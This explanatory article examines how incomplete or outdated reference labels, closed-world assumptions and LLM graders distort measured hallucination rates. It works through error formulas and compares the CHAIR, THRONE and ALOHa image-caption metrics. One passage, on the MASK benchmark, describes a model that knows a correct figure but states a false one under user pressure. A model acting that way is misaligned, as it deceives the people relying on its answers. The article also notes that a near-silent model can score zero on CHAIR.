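# How Incomplete Ground Truth Distorts Measured Honesty and Hallucination Rates in AI Models

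## What is a hallucination rate measured against?

AI models sometimes make false statements, such as citing a court ruling that does not exist or describing a dog in a photograph that has none. Researchers call this hallucination. They compare models by their hallucination rate, the share of a model's statements or responses that an evaluation counts as fabricated. To count fabrications, an evaluation needs a reference to check the statements against, such as a list of the objects in a photograph, an answer key, a set of documents, or a database. Many papers call this reference ground truth.

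Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with a bowl, a fork, a vase and, half hidden behind the vase, a cup. The people who labelled the photograph listed everything except the cup. If a model describes the scene and correctly mentions the cup, the evaluation counts it as a fabrication because it isn't on the list, and the model's hallucination rate rises.

### Extracting, comparing, counting

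To measure a hallucination rate, an evaluation extracts checkable statements from the model's output, compares each one with the reference, and counts the failures. A widely used procedure for image descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program picks the object words out of a caption and looks each one up in the labels for that image. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) states the rule that an object counts as hallucinated if it appears in the caption but not in the labels. CHAIR reports hallucinated objects as a share of all objects mentioned, and captions with at least one hallucinated object as a share of all captions. One hallucinated object in a caption that names twenty adds little to the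 share of objects, but it makes the whole caption count as hallucinated.

Longer text takes more steps to check. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, tests them on paragraph-length answers about topics from Wikipedia. A language model splits each answer into small claims. For example, one sentence about the flag of the Japanese empress becomes separate claims about its chrysanthemum, its white background and its square shape. A search step finds the five Wikipedia passages closest to each claim, and the same language model decides whether they support it. The grader is whatever makes that decision, whether a rule, a model or a person.

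A hallucination rate also depends on which questions are in the denominator. In the short-question part of HalluLens, the rate is the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, which is only about 8% of all questions.

Errors can arise before a model's output is compared with the reference. CHAIR matches strings and repeatedly counted the colour orange as the fruit, so *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) excludes the word from its main results. Hedges can also cause errors. "There is probably a cup" is a weaker claim than "there is a cup", and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the extraction step should preserve the difference.

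### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a true statement that the evaluation counts as a hallucination. A miss is a false statement that the evaluation counts as true or never checks.

| | Counted as a hallucination | Counted as true, or not checked |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement** | False alarm | Correct pass |
| **False statement** | Correct detection | Miss |

The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of true statements that the evaluation counts as hallucinations. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of false statements that it does not count as hallucinations. These two rates and the true rate of fabrication determine the hallucination rate that the evaluation reports.

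Missing entries, like the cup, produce false alarms. They are common in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs whose labels CHAIR normally uses. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled 5,000 COCO images and raised the number of marked objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. It found 16,219 objects that had no box in the original labels and only 254 with the wrong class. Most of the overlooked objects were small. A stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on, leaves 2,685. The 40% overstates the gap for caption checking, because CHAIR accepts the word "cup" if just one cup in the picture is labelled, and because the new count also includes regions and groups that the original scheme set aside.

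Wrong labels can hide real errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the COCO labels behind POPE, a test that asks models whether a given object is in an image. They found a scooter labeled "motorcycle" and parsley on a plate labeled "broccoli". POPE therefore marks a model correct if it mistakes the parsley for broccoli, and wrong if it says there is no broccoli.

CHAIR evaluations still use COCO's list of 80 categories, as in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026). With this closed vocabulary, the evaluation misses a chandelier that the model invents, because chandeliers are not on the list. The boundaries between categories can also be unclear. Neuhaus and Hein found COCO inconsistent on whether a teddy bear is a bear, and they set such cases aside as ambiguous.

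Answer keys have a similar weakness, because an answer that means the same as the stored one may be marked wrong for its wording. Some grading instructions explicitly allow for variation. Those in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tell the grader to accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung", and to accept 115k, 120k and 124k for the same quantity but reject 113k. Allowing different spellings does not help when the key requires a particular kind of answer. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, includes a question about what "WIKI" stands for, and the stored answer is that it does not stand for anything. Bang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 models were marked incorrect on this question after explaining that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki".

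Some stored answers were correct when they were written but are now outdated. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, though India has since overtaken it. A model that answers India is therefore wrongly flagged as hallucinating, while one that answers China is marked correct. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with current answers retrieved automatically from the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched, depending on the benchmark. These figures carry some error, since human reviewers judged the automatic retrieval correct in about 90% of the cases they examined.

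### What absence from the record proves

CHAIR counts the unlabelled cup as a fabrication only because it treats anything missing from the labels as absent from the picture. Logicians call this rule the closed-world assumption. The classic account is Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978). In Reiter's example, a user who finds no entry in an airline database for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities.

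Under the open-world assumption, a fact's absence from a database does not show that it is false. Reiter illustrates this with a small table of four teachers and their students, in which teachers *c* and *d* are never listed with student B. A reader asked who does not teach B would naturally answer *c* and *d*. Under the open-world assumption, the question has no answer, because the database does not include the fact that *c* does not teach B, or that any other teacher doesn't. Listing every negative fact would solve this, but negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so database designers store only the positive facts and treat missing ones as false.

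Reiter notes that this shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If whoever maintains the table does not know whether *a* teaches a certain student, the missing entry no longer means "no". An airline can meet this condition because it decides which flights exist, but someone labeling a crowded street scene does not decide what is in it.

The locally closed world is a compromise between the two assumptions, in which absence counts as falsehood only for kinds of fact that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a software service whose record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval for release. If the list of approvals is complete, the service has no approval; otherwise, its status is unknown. COCO fits this pattern. Its makers set out to label all 80 categories in every image, so a missing label for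 a person is supposed to mean that no person is there. Chandeliers aren't among those categories, so a missing label for one doesn't show whether the image contains one. But a declaration of completeness can be wrong. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the images, they found unlabeled people behind glass and an unlabeled strip of carrot in a coleslaw, though the annotators had supposedly covered both categories in full.

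A language model used as a grader must also apply the intended rule. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models small logic problems in which only the rule for missing facts changed. Where that change altered the correct answer, individual models got between 18% and 99% of the scenarios right under all the rules. These were not grading tasks, but a grader has to follow the same kind of instruction.

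An evaluation that does not assume a closed world needs two labels for statements the reference does not confirm. A statement is refuted if the reference contradicts it, and unsupported if the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a novel's author contains only a name. An answer that gives a different name is refuted. If an answer gives the right name and adds the author's birthplace, the birthplace is unsupported but may well be true.

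Many graders merge two criteria for hallucination, which Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compare in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or asserts a specific detail that is untrue. A correct answer with nothing added passes both criteria, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail added, fails both. If a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, it is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

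The disagreement can be very large. A human annotator judging factual correctness found hallucinations in 51% of 300 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The grader GPT-5.4 marked 99% of the same answers as hallucinated when given a faithfulness instruction, and 59% when given an instruction that separated absence from contradiction. Measured against the annotator, *f* fell from 98% to 27%, while *m* rose from zero to 11%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate for these answers barely changed, from 54% to 52%, so the effect of a loosely worded instruction depends heavily on the grader. These comparisons rely on one person's judgement, although a second annotator who labelled a third of the study's 900 answers agreed closely with the first.

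Researchers disagree about whether an unsupported statement counts as a hallucination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, include statements that a human expert judges "unverified" if the model presents them without qualification. HalluLens counts unverifiable short answers as hallucinations because each of its questions has an answer in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues would mark as unknown a claim that nobody can evaluate. Counting unverifiable statements as hallucinations is defensible in medicine or law, where an uncheckable assertion can do harm even if it is true. But the resulting rate depends on how much of a model's output the reference covers as well as how much of it is false.

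### The world, the document and the training data

Even with a flawless reference, researchers can't judge whether a reply is a hallucination until they decide what the reference should represent. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would call it true.

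The word "hallucination" is used for three different faults. A statement can be false about the world (a failure of factuality), unsupported by a document the model has to work from (a failure of faithfulness to a source), or in conflict with the model's training data. HalluLens (Bang et al.) reserves the word for conflict with the input or the training data and treats factuality as a separate problem. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, HalluLens classes the answer as a factual error and not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data even though Paris had hosted the Games by then. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" is true of the world but counts as a hallucination because it conflicts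 with the document.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Access to fresh documents can correct the Tokyo answer but does not help a model that ignores the document it was given. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also adopts the distinction and runs the HalluLens tasks. However, the meaning of "extrinsic" varies between papers. In HalluLens, an "extrinsic" hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. The older *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applies the word, in image captioning, to objects whose presence the image cannot confirm, which is close to "unsupported" in the sense above.

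Conflict with training data is also the hardest of the three to measure. Developers seldom publish the full data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. But Wikipedia is only part of their training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which also checks claims against Wikipedia pages, acknowledges that those pages may not support every correct claim a model makes. A true claim that a model learned from a textbook can therefore count as a hallucination even though it is consistent with the training data.

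A model is accurate if its beliefs match the world, and honest if its statements match its beliefs, which includes admitting when it does not know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with ground truth. It defines a belief as a fact that the model has internalised consistently and that guides its answers. A model that sincerely repeats a common error is honest but inaccurate. If a model knows the right figure but gives a false one under pressure from a user, it is dishonest despite its accurate belief. Abstention, in which a model declines to answer or says that it does not know, can be the honest response to a question beyond its knowledge. It reduces the number of false statements without making the model better informed.

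## How far can an incomplete reference move the measured rate?

An observed hallucination rate adds together two kinds of flag: correct ones on false statements, and false alarms on true ones. Let *h* be the true rate, the share of a model's statements that are false. The evaluation catches all of these except the misses, which contributes *h*(1 − *m*) to the observed rate. The other 1 − *h* of the statements are true, and the evaluation flags a fraction *f* of them, which contributes (1 − *h*)*f*. So:

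observed rate = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as a textbook result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

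Suppose a model makes 10,000 statements, of which 5% are false, and the evaluation has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. The evaluation flags 400 of the 500 false statements and 475 of the 9,500 true ones. That makes 875 flags, an observed rate of 8.75% for a model whose true rate is 5%. Only about 46% of the flags fall on false statements. True statements outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

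With the same *f* and *m*, the result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| True rate *h* | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 91% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

False alarms and misses cancel at a true rate of 20%. Above that point the model looks better than it is, and below it the model looks worse. The crossover is at *f*/(*f* + *m*). Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates accuracy for models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for better ones.

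The formula reproduces GPT-5.4's results in the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues. Given a true rate of 51% and the grader's measured errors, it gives measured rates of 59% under the more careful instruction and 99% under the faithfulness instruction.

Audits of real graders have also found that only about half of flags are correct. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited every claim that an automatic checker had marked as refuted. They found that 45% to 51% were real hallucinations, depending on how the checker retrieved its evidence. The share can differ between models under one grader. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a grader screened two small models' answers to 312 clinical questions for dangerous advice, with three prompts per model. It flagged 30 answers by Gemma 3n and one by Gemma 4. A second AI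 model reviewed the flags and judged about 21 of the 30 to be serious errors, but the single Gemma 4 answer was standard first aid for a choking child. One flag is too few to estimate a rate from, and no clinician confirmed the review. Still, the result fits the formula, which predicts that most flags will be false alarms when a model rarely errs.

### A floor under the score

Rearranging the formula separates the part that depends on the model's errors from the part that does not:

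observed rate = *f* + *h*(1 − *f* − *m*)

As *h* falls towards zero, the observed rate approaches *f*. In the table, a model that never fabricates still scores 5%. Halving the true rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the observed rate only from 5.75% to about 5.4%. With 10,000 independent statements per model, sampling noise could easily produce a gap of that size, though the same improvement would be clear with a perfect reference.

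Image captioning has moved some way towards such a floor. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) examines phrases such as "a bench for people to sit on", which name an object without claiming that it is in the picture. CHAIR counts about half of these harmless mentions as hallucinations. The error comes from the extraction step rather than the labels, but it adds to the observed rate in the same way. The older LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated 28.2% of the objects it asserted, and only 1.3% of its object mentions were harmless ones. For four newer models, the hallucination rate was 5.7% to 8.9%, while harmless mentions rose to between 4.2% and 5.0%. As a result, harmless mentions make up about 2% of what CHAIR counts as hallucination for LLaVA-1.5 and 28% to 37% for the newer models. The study used the COCO labels as the record of what each picture contains, so some of the remaining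 flags are probably false alarms too.

Tests that count wrong answers can have the same floor. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, a faulty reference solution or the grader. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. The other four cases were errors in the model's physics, so better physics would have removed very few of these failures. The audit left out questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts, and real mistakes may be more common among those.

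Researchers often respond to a floor by retiring the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe a typical life cycle in which scores level off at 90% to 95%, researchers blame the remaining errors on label noise, and attention shifts to harder tests. They rechecked samples from fifteen such benchmarks. On most of them, faulty labels or questions explained more than half of the apparent failures, but the noise also hid real failures on easy questions. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested in early 2025 failed to identify "it" as the coffee. A floor can therefore make a good model look worse than it is and also give its developers an excuse to ignore its real errors.

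### Comparing two models

If two models have the same *f* and *m*, the floor cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − *f* − *m*)

With *f* at 5% and *m* at 20%, models with true rates of 4% and 2% have measured rates of 8% and 6.5%. The measured rates rank the models correctly, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. The relative difference shrinks more, since the better model's true rate is half the other's but its measured rate is only about a fifth lower.

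The models stay in the correct order as long as *f* + *m* is below 1. At exactly 1, the evaluation flags true and false statements equally often and, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the observed rate carries no information about the true one. Above 1, the better model gets the worse score. At any value other than 1, anyone who knows *f* and *m* can invert the formula to estimate *h*.

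Some graders come close to that point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured 1 − *f* − *m* for two graders on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 4 31B had values of 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics for the two models it graded. Mistral Large had values of only 0.14 and 0.18 on law, so a true gap of 10 points between models graded with the same *f* and *m* would appear as less than 2. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 had a value of 0.02 under the faithfulness instruction.

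With unequal error, the order can reverse even when both error rates are low. Suppose model A fabricates less than model B but draws more false alarms:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate *h* | 4% | 6% |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 8% | 2% |
| Miss rate *m* | 20% | 20% |
| False statements flagged, as a share of all statements | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| True statements flagged, as a share of all statements | 7.7% | 1.9% |
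| Observed rate | 10.9% | 6.7% |

Model A makes a third fewer false statements than Model B, but its observed rate is more than 1.5 times B's. A much smaller difference in false-alarm rates would have hidden A's advantage. If A's false-alarm rate were 3.6% and B's were 2%, their observed rates would be equal.

Differences in the miss rate matter less when fabrication is rare, because only false statements can be missed. For a model with a true rate of 5%, raising *m* by 10 points lowers the observed rate by 0.5 points, while raising *f* by 10 points increases it by 9.5 points.

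A grader with good overall accuracy can still have error rates that differ between prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and compared how often they made unsupported claims under different prompts. The automatic grader had an F1 score of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect). But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (1 of 38) to 33.3% under another (7 of 21). These counts are small, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

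Crayton then rescored 300 matched cases using a second language model as the standard, because no human had labelled the responses. In the automatic grader's scores, a prompt expressing certainty had raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. In the second model's scores, the increase was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. The other two comparisons kept their direction.

Fiedler found that grading by Mistral Large reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, 76.6% against 71.8%, but Mistral Large scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. Mistral Large saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, so the reversal came from how it judged the reasoning and not from a gap in the answer key. But *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets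 Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that correcting the labels in the image sets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of models.

### Why knowledgeable models may draw more false alarms

If every true fact had the same chance of being missing from the reference, whichever model stated it, missing entries would give all models the same *f*. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) makes a similar simplification in analysing databases of facts, where it gives each true fact a fixed probability of being missing. The gaps in real references are less even. For example, most of the objects missing from COCO's labels are small.

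Suppose a photograph shows ten obvious objects, all labelled, and ten small ones, two of them unlabelled. A model that correctly names only the obvious objects has a false-alarm rate *f* of zero. If a second model correctly names all twenty, two of its twenty true statements count as hallucinations, and its *f* is 10%. The second model ranks lower even though it names more objects and makes no errors. The same can happen with text when a model adds true details that are missing from the reference.

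A related problem arises in product labelling, where a system can score well by offering few labels if the reference lists few per product. *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024) describes a system, GROOV, that produced about three labels on average when asked for ten. On sparsely labelled Amazon products, GROOV had the highest F1 of the systems compared, 62.5, because its short lists happened to match the short reference lists. It came last on a measure that required each system to produce more labels.

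*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) avoids part of this penalty when scoring image captions. If a caption contains a detail that the human-written reference lacks, the grader checks the image and does not count the detail as a hallucination if the image supports it. The evaluation also counts facts that a caption leaves out, so a short or cautious caption does not look better than it is.

Detail also brings real errors. Hsu and colleagues found that hallucinated objects tend to come later in captions than objects that are really there. A model that writes more may therefore have both a higher *f* and a higher *h*, and we can't separate the two from its observed rate alone. Assuming that the objects counted as errors are really there whenever a model is detailed would be as much of a mistake as taking its score at face value.

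### Long responses

Length has a further effect when an evaluation scores whole responses, as CHAIR's caption-level rate does, because a single false alarm makes the whole caption count as hallucinated. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which reports this rate, asks for detailed descriptions and allows captions of up to 512 tokens, enough for several hundred words.

Suppose a model names only objects that are really in the picture, and the evaluation has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one as a hallucination. If these errors are independent, the chance that none of the *n* objects in a description is flagged is 0.98ⁿ. The evaluation therefore wrongly flags 18% of descriptions with ten objects and 33% of those with twenty, although the object-level rate is 2% in both cases. Two models that never hallucinate can thus differ by 15 points just because one writes longer descriptions.

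When a model does make errors, the same response can contain both false alarms and misses. With the earlier figures of 5% for *h*, 5% for *f* and 20% for *m*, about 40% of ten-object descriptions contain a fabricated object, but the evaluation flags 60%. Some of those flags are correct only by accident, because the evaluation missed the fabricated object and flagged a real one.

False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. If the annotators skipped a whole shelf of crockery, a model that describes the shelf gets several false alarms in one caption, while captions of carefully labelled images get none. This clustering lowers the share of captions wrongly flagged, because a single false alarm is enough to flag a caption. At 2% per object, twenty-object captions average 0.4 false alarms each. If the affected captions contain two on average, the evaluation wrongly flags 20% of captions,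 compared with 33% if false alarms were independent. The share would fall to 2% if either every object in a caption drew a false alarm or none did, and could reach at most 40%, if no caption had more than one.

Real hallucinations also cluster, which affects the true response-level rate in the same way. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses to questions about documents and found hallucinations in 12 of them, or 30%. Those 12 responses contained about 31 hallucinations, averaging four per faulty response from Gemini and 1.5 per faulty response from ChatGPT. If the same 31 had been distributed independently across all 40 responses, about 54% of the responses would have contained at least one.

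## How do fixed object lists misjudge free descriptions of images?

In 2018, most captioning models described a photograph in one short sentence. Researchers scored the sentence by its similarity to ones people had written about the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues showed that this could give a higher score to a caption that mentioned an object not in the picture. For a picture of a woman on the phone, one model's caption described her on a bench that was not there and scored 0.87 on a common similarity measure. Another model's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone and scored 0.54. CHAIR ignores the wording and checks only whether the objects in a caption are in the picture.

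### Scoring one caption by hand

CHAIR checks captions only for the 80 object categories that COCO's annotators outlined. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one object and does not also count a dog. It ignores words that are not on the list.

The reference for each image combines the object categories that annotators outlined with the objects mentioned in five captions that people wrote for the image. The program finds objects in these captions in the same way as in the model's caption. An object in the model's caption counts as hallucinated if it appears in neither source. CHAIRᵢ is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIRₛ is the share of all captions that contain a hallucinated object.

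Suppose a photograph shows two women on chairs outside a café, and a model writes, "Two women sit on a bench at a small table with a hot dog and a cup, under a chandelier." The photograph has no bench or chandelier. COCO's annotators outlined the women, the chairs, the hot dog and the cup. They left out the small table because COCO's category for tables is "dining table", but one person's caption reads "Two women at a table outside a café".

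| Word in the caption | Category | Outlined? | In a human caption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | person | yes | yes | real |
| bench | bench | no | no | hallucinated |
| table | dining table | no | yes | real |
| hot dog | hot dog | yes | no | real |
| cup | cup | yes | no | real |
| chandelier | none | – | – | not counted |

One of the five counted objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 20%, and CHAIRₛ counts the caption as hallucinated. Checking against the outlines alone would have counted the table as a second error and raised CHAIRᵢ to 40%. Checking against the human captions alone would have counted the hot dog and the cup as errors, but not the table, for a rate of 60%. The model actually invented two of the six things it named, or 33%.

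Rohrbach and colleagues found the same pattern in real captions. Hallucination rates were higher when they checked captions against only COCO's object outlines or only its human-written captions. They call these higher rates "practically incorrect" but print no figures for this check. People use "table" for many objects that COCO's annotators did not outline, and they rarely mention everything in a scene.

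Combining the sources removes false alarms but also adds errors to the reference. If a caption mentions an orange shirt, string matching adds the fruit to the list of objects in the image, so a model that wrongly reports an orange is not marked as hallucinating.

### Inventions that pass

The chandelier is the simplest kind of miss, and it is common when captions describe images from outside the COCO dataset. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested CHAIR on photographs from another collection, Flickr30k. CHAIR flagged nothing in a caption that included a nonexistent nun and some nonexistent bread, and it flagged only the chair in a caption with four nonexistent objects.

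The synonym list also makes CHAIR miss some hallucinations. It counts both "mother" and "father" as "person", so CHAIR passed a caption that mentioned a father when the picture showed only children. CHAIR also doesn't check how many objects of a category are present. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* points out that if a photograph shows one person, on the left, and the caption adds another on the right, both mentions pass because the category is present.

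Misspelled object names probably go uncounted too. Sample captions in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) include "cell phons", which an exact string match would likely skip. The mention is then left out of both the numerator and the denominator, whether or not the image shows a phone.

CHAIRᵢ's denominator leaves a larger loophole because it counts only the objects a model mentions. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gets a hallucination rate of zero by correctly naming a single object in one image and writing "A natural scene" for all the others.

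### Words that claim nothing

Most false alarms come from matching words without regard to context. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair because "seat" is on its list of synonyms. In a description of a fruit shop, CHAIR counted "customers" and "shoppers" as hallucinated people, although the text only said that the display might appeal to them.

CHAIR can count harmless mentions of objects as hallucinations, such as those Hsu and colleagues tallied. *Robustness of Internal Signals*, an October 2026 study, gives the example of a caption saying that an empty park looks like a great place for people to spend a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It would also count "cat" if a caption quoted that word from a shirt. The study had to exclude the word "orange", which caused trouble mainly with two fairly recent models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.

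CHAIR can also penalize a model for hedging. In an example from Petryk and colleagues, a caption offered "chair or table" as alternatives, and CHAIR flagged the table as a hallucination.

To measure this noise, the October study gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caption without the image and asked which of CHAIR's words referred to objects in the picture. For three of the six models, Claude removed 10% to 15% of all mentions. This is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the removed words will have matched a label by luck. For example, "people" in a remark about people who might enjoy the park counts as correct if someone happens to be in the picture.

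These chance matches lower the reported rate because they count as mentions but are not flagged. If 10 of 100 mentions are invented objects and 12 are not claims about the picture, the correct rate is 10 out of 88, or 11.4%. If CHAIR flags the 10 invented objects and four of the 12, it reports 14%. If it flags none of the 12, it reports 10%.

### A language model as the reader

THRONE keeps the 80 categories but replaces the string match with a language model. The model being tested describes an image in detail. The language model then reads the description and answers a question about each category, such as whether there is a banana in the image. With 5,000 COCO images, that makes 400,000 judgements for each model tested. Kaul and colleagues use three versions of FLAN-T5, a small open model, and three wordings of the question. They keep a judgement only if all nine answers agree, which discards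 2% to 4% of the judgements for most tested models.

They then compare the judgements with COCO's labels and report precision, the share of described objects that the labels confirm, and recall, the share of labelled objects that the model described. Reporting recall closes the loophole, because a model that answers "A natural scene" every time has almost none. The chandelier still isn't counted, because it isn't in one of COCO's 80 object categories.

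To compare THRONE with CHAIR, Kaul and colleagues had people check 165 descriptions by eleven models. For each model, they drew ten descriptions where the two methods disagreed and five where the methods agreed.

| | Judgements checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, where they agree | 157 | 4 | 2.5% |
| THRONE, where they disagree | 376 | 30 | 8.0% |
| CHAIR, where they disagree | 477 | 111 | 23.3% |

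The methods agreed on about 70% of all descriptions. Weighting the rows by their share of descriptions gives an error rate of about 4% for THRONE and 9% for CHAIR, which the paper reports as precision of 96% and 91%. Many of THRONE's remaining errors came from COCO's definitions. For example, COCO classes computer monitors as "tv", whereas a language model does not.

The 96% measures how well THRONE reads text, not whether its judgments about hallucination are correct. For this comparison, people did FLAN-T5's task using COCO's definitions. Kaul and colleagues do not describe anyone checking the labels against the photographs. Suppose a description mentions a cup that is in the photograph but has no label. A person and FLAN-T5 will agree that the description mentions a cup, so the comparison will record no error, even though THRONE will wrongly count the cup as a hallucination.

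In a second check, reviewers went through 90 of the descriptions and found 71 objects that the evaluation had counted as false. They classed 69 as hallucinations and two as confusions between similar things, such as taking a squash racket for a tennis racket. The reviewers may well have looked at the photographs, since it is hard to see how they could have told these errors apart otherwise. But the results have no category for objects that were in the image but missing from the labels, and it's unclear whether the reviewers found none or weren't looking for any.

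Kaul and colleagues rely on an estimate from COCO's makers that the annotators marked at least one example of about 99% of the categories present in an image. If that is right, and if models mention labelled and unlabelled categories equally often, missing labels add a false-alarm rate *f* of only about 1%. The rate would be higher for a model that is good at detecting small or half-hidden objects.

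A longer list of objects makes the labels harder to trust. When Kaul and colleagues repeated the test on Objects365, which has 365 categories, precision fell for all eleven models, with the best dropping from 87% to 58%. With more categories, models can invent more objects and annotators can overlook more. The models also had not trained on these images, whereas many had trained on COCO's. The figures are not enough to tell how much each of these three factors contributed to the drop. The models' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after the researchers excluded one outlier.

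### Matching without a list

ALOHa, the measure that Petryk and colleagues propose, has no fixed list of objects. ChatGPT extracts objects with their attributes, such as "purple shirt", from the model's caption and from the human captions of the same image. An object detector trained on COCO's categories adds any objects it finds in the image.

The rules for comparing the two sets allow vague descriptions but penalize incorrect details. If a human caption mentions a white shirt, "shirt" is accepted but "purple shirt" is not. If a caption says "fork or knife", only one of them needs to be present, and there is no penalty for anything the caption describes as only possible.

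A second model then scores how similar in meaning each object in the caption is to each object in the reference. The program pairs the caption's objects with the reference's, one to one, to maximize total similarity. Each object in the caption gets the similarity score of its pair, from 0 to 1, and a low score marks a likely hallucination. If the reference has a dog, "wolf" scores higher than "potato". The caption gets the score of its lowest-scoring object.

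Petryk and colleagues tested each measure's localisation accuracy, which is how often it picks out a hallucinated object in a caption that contains one. They used three sets of captions. In HAT, trained annotators marked every wrong word in 490 machine-written captions of COCO images, 400 of them for testing. FOIL takes captions of COCO images and swaps one object for a similar one, such as a bus for a car. nocaps-FOIL does the same to 2,500 captions from nocaps, a collection that includes many objects outside COCO's categories.

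| Test set | CHAIR | ALOHa | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% | +13.6 |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% | +30.8 |
| FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% | −39.0 |

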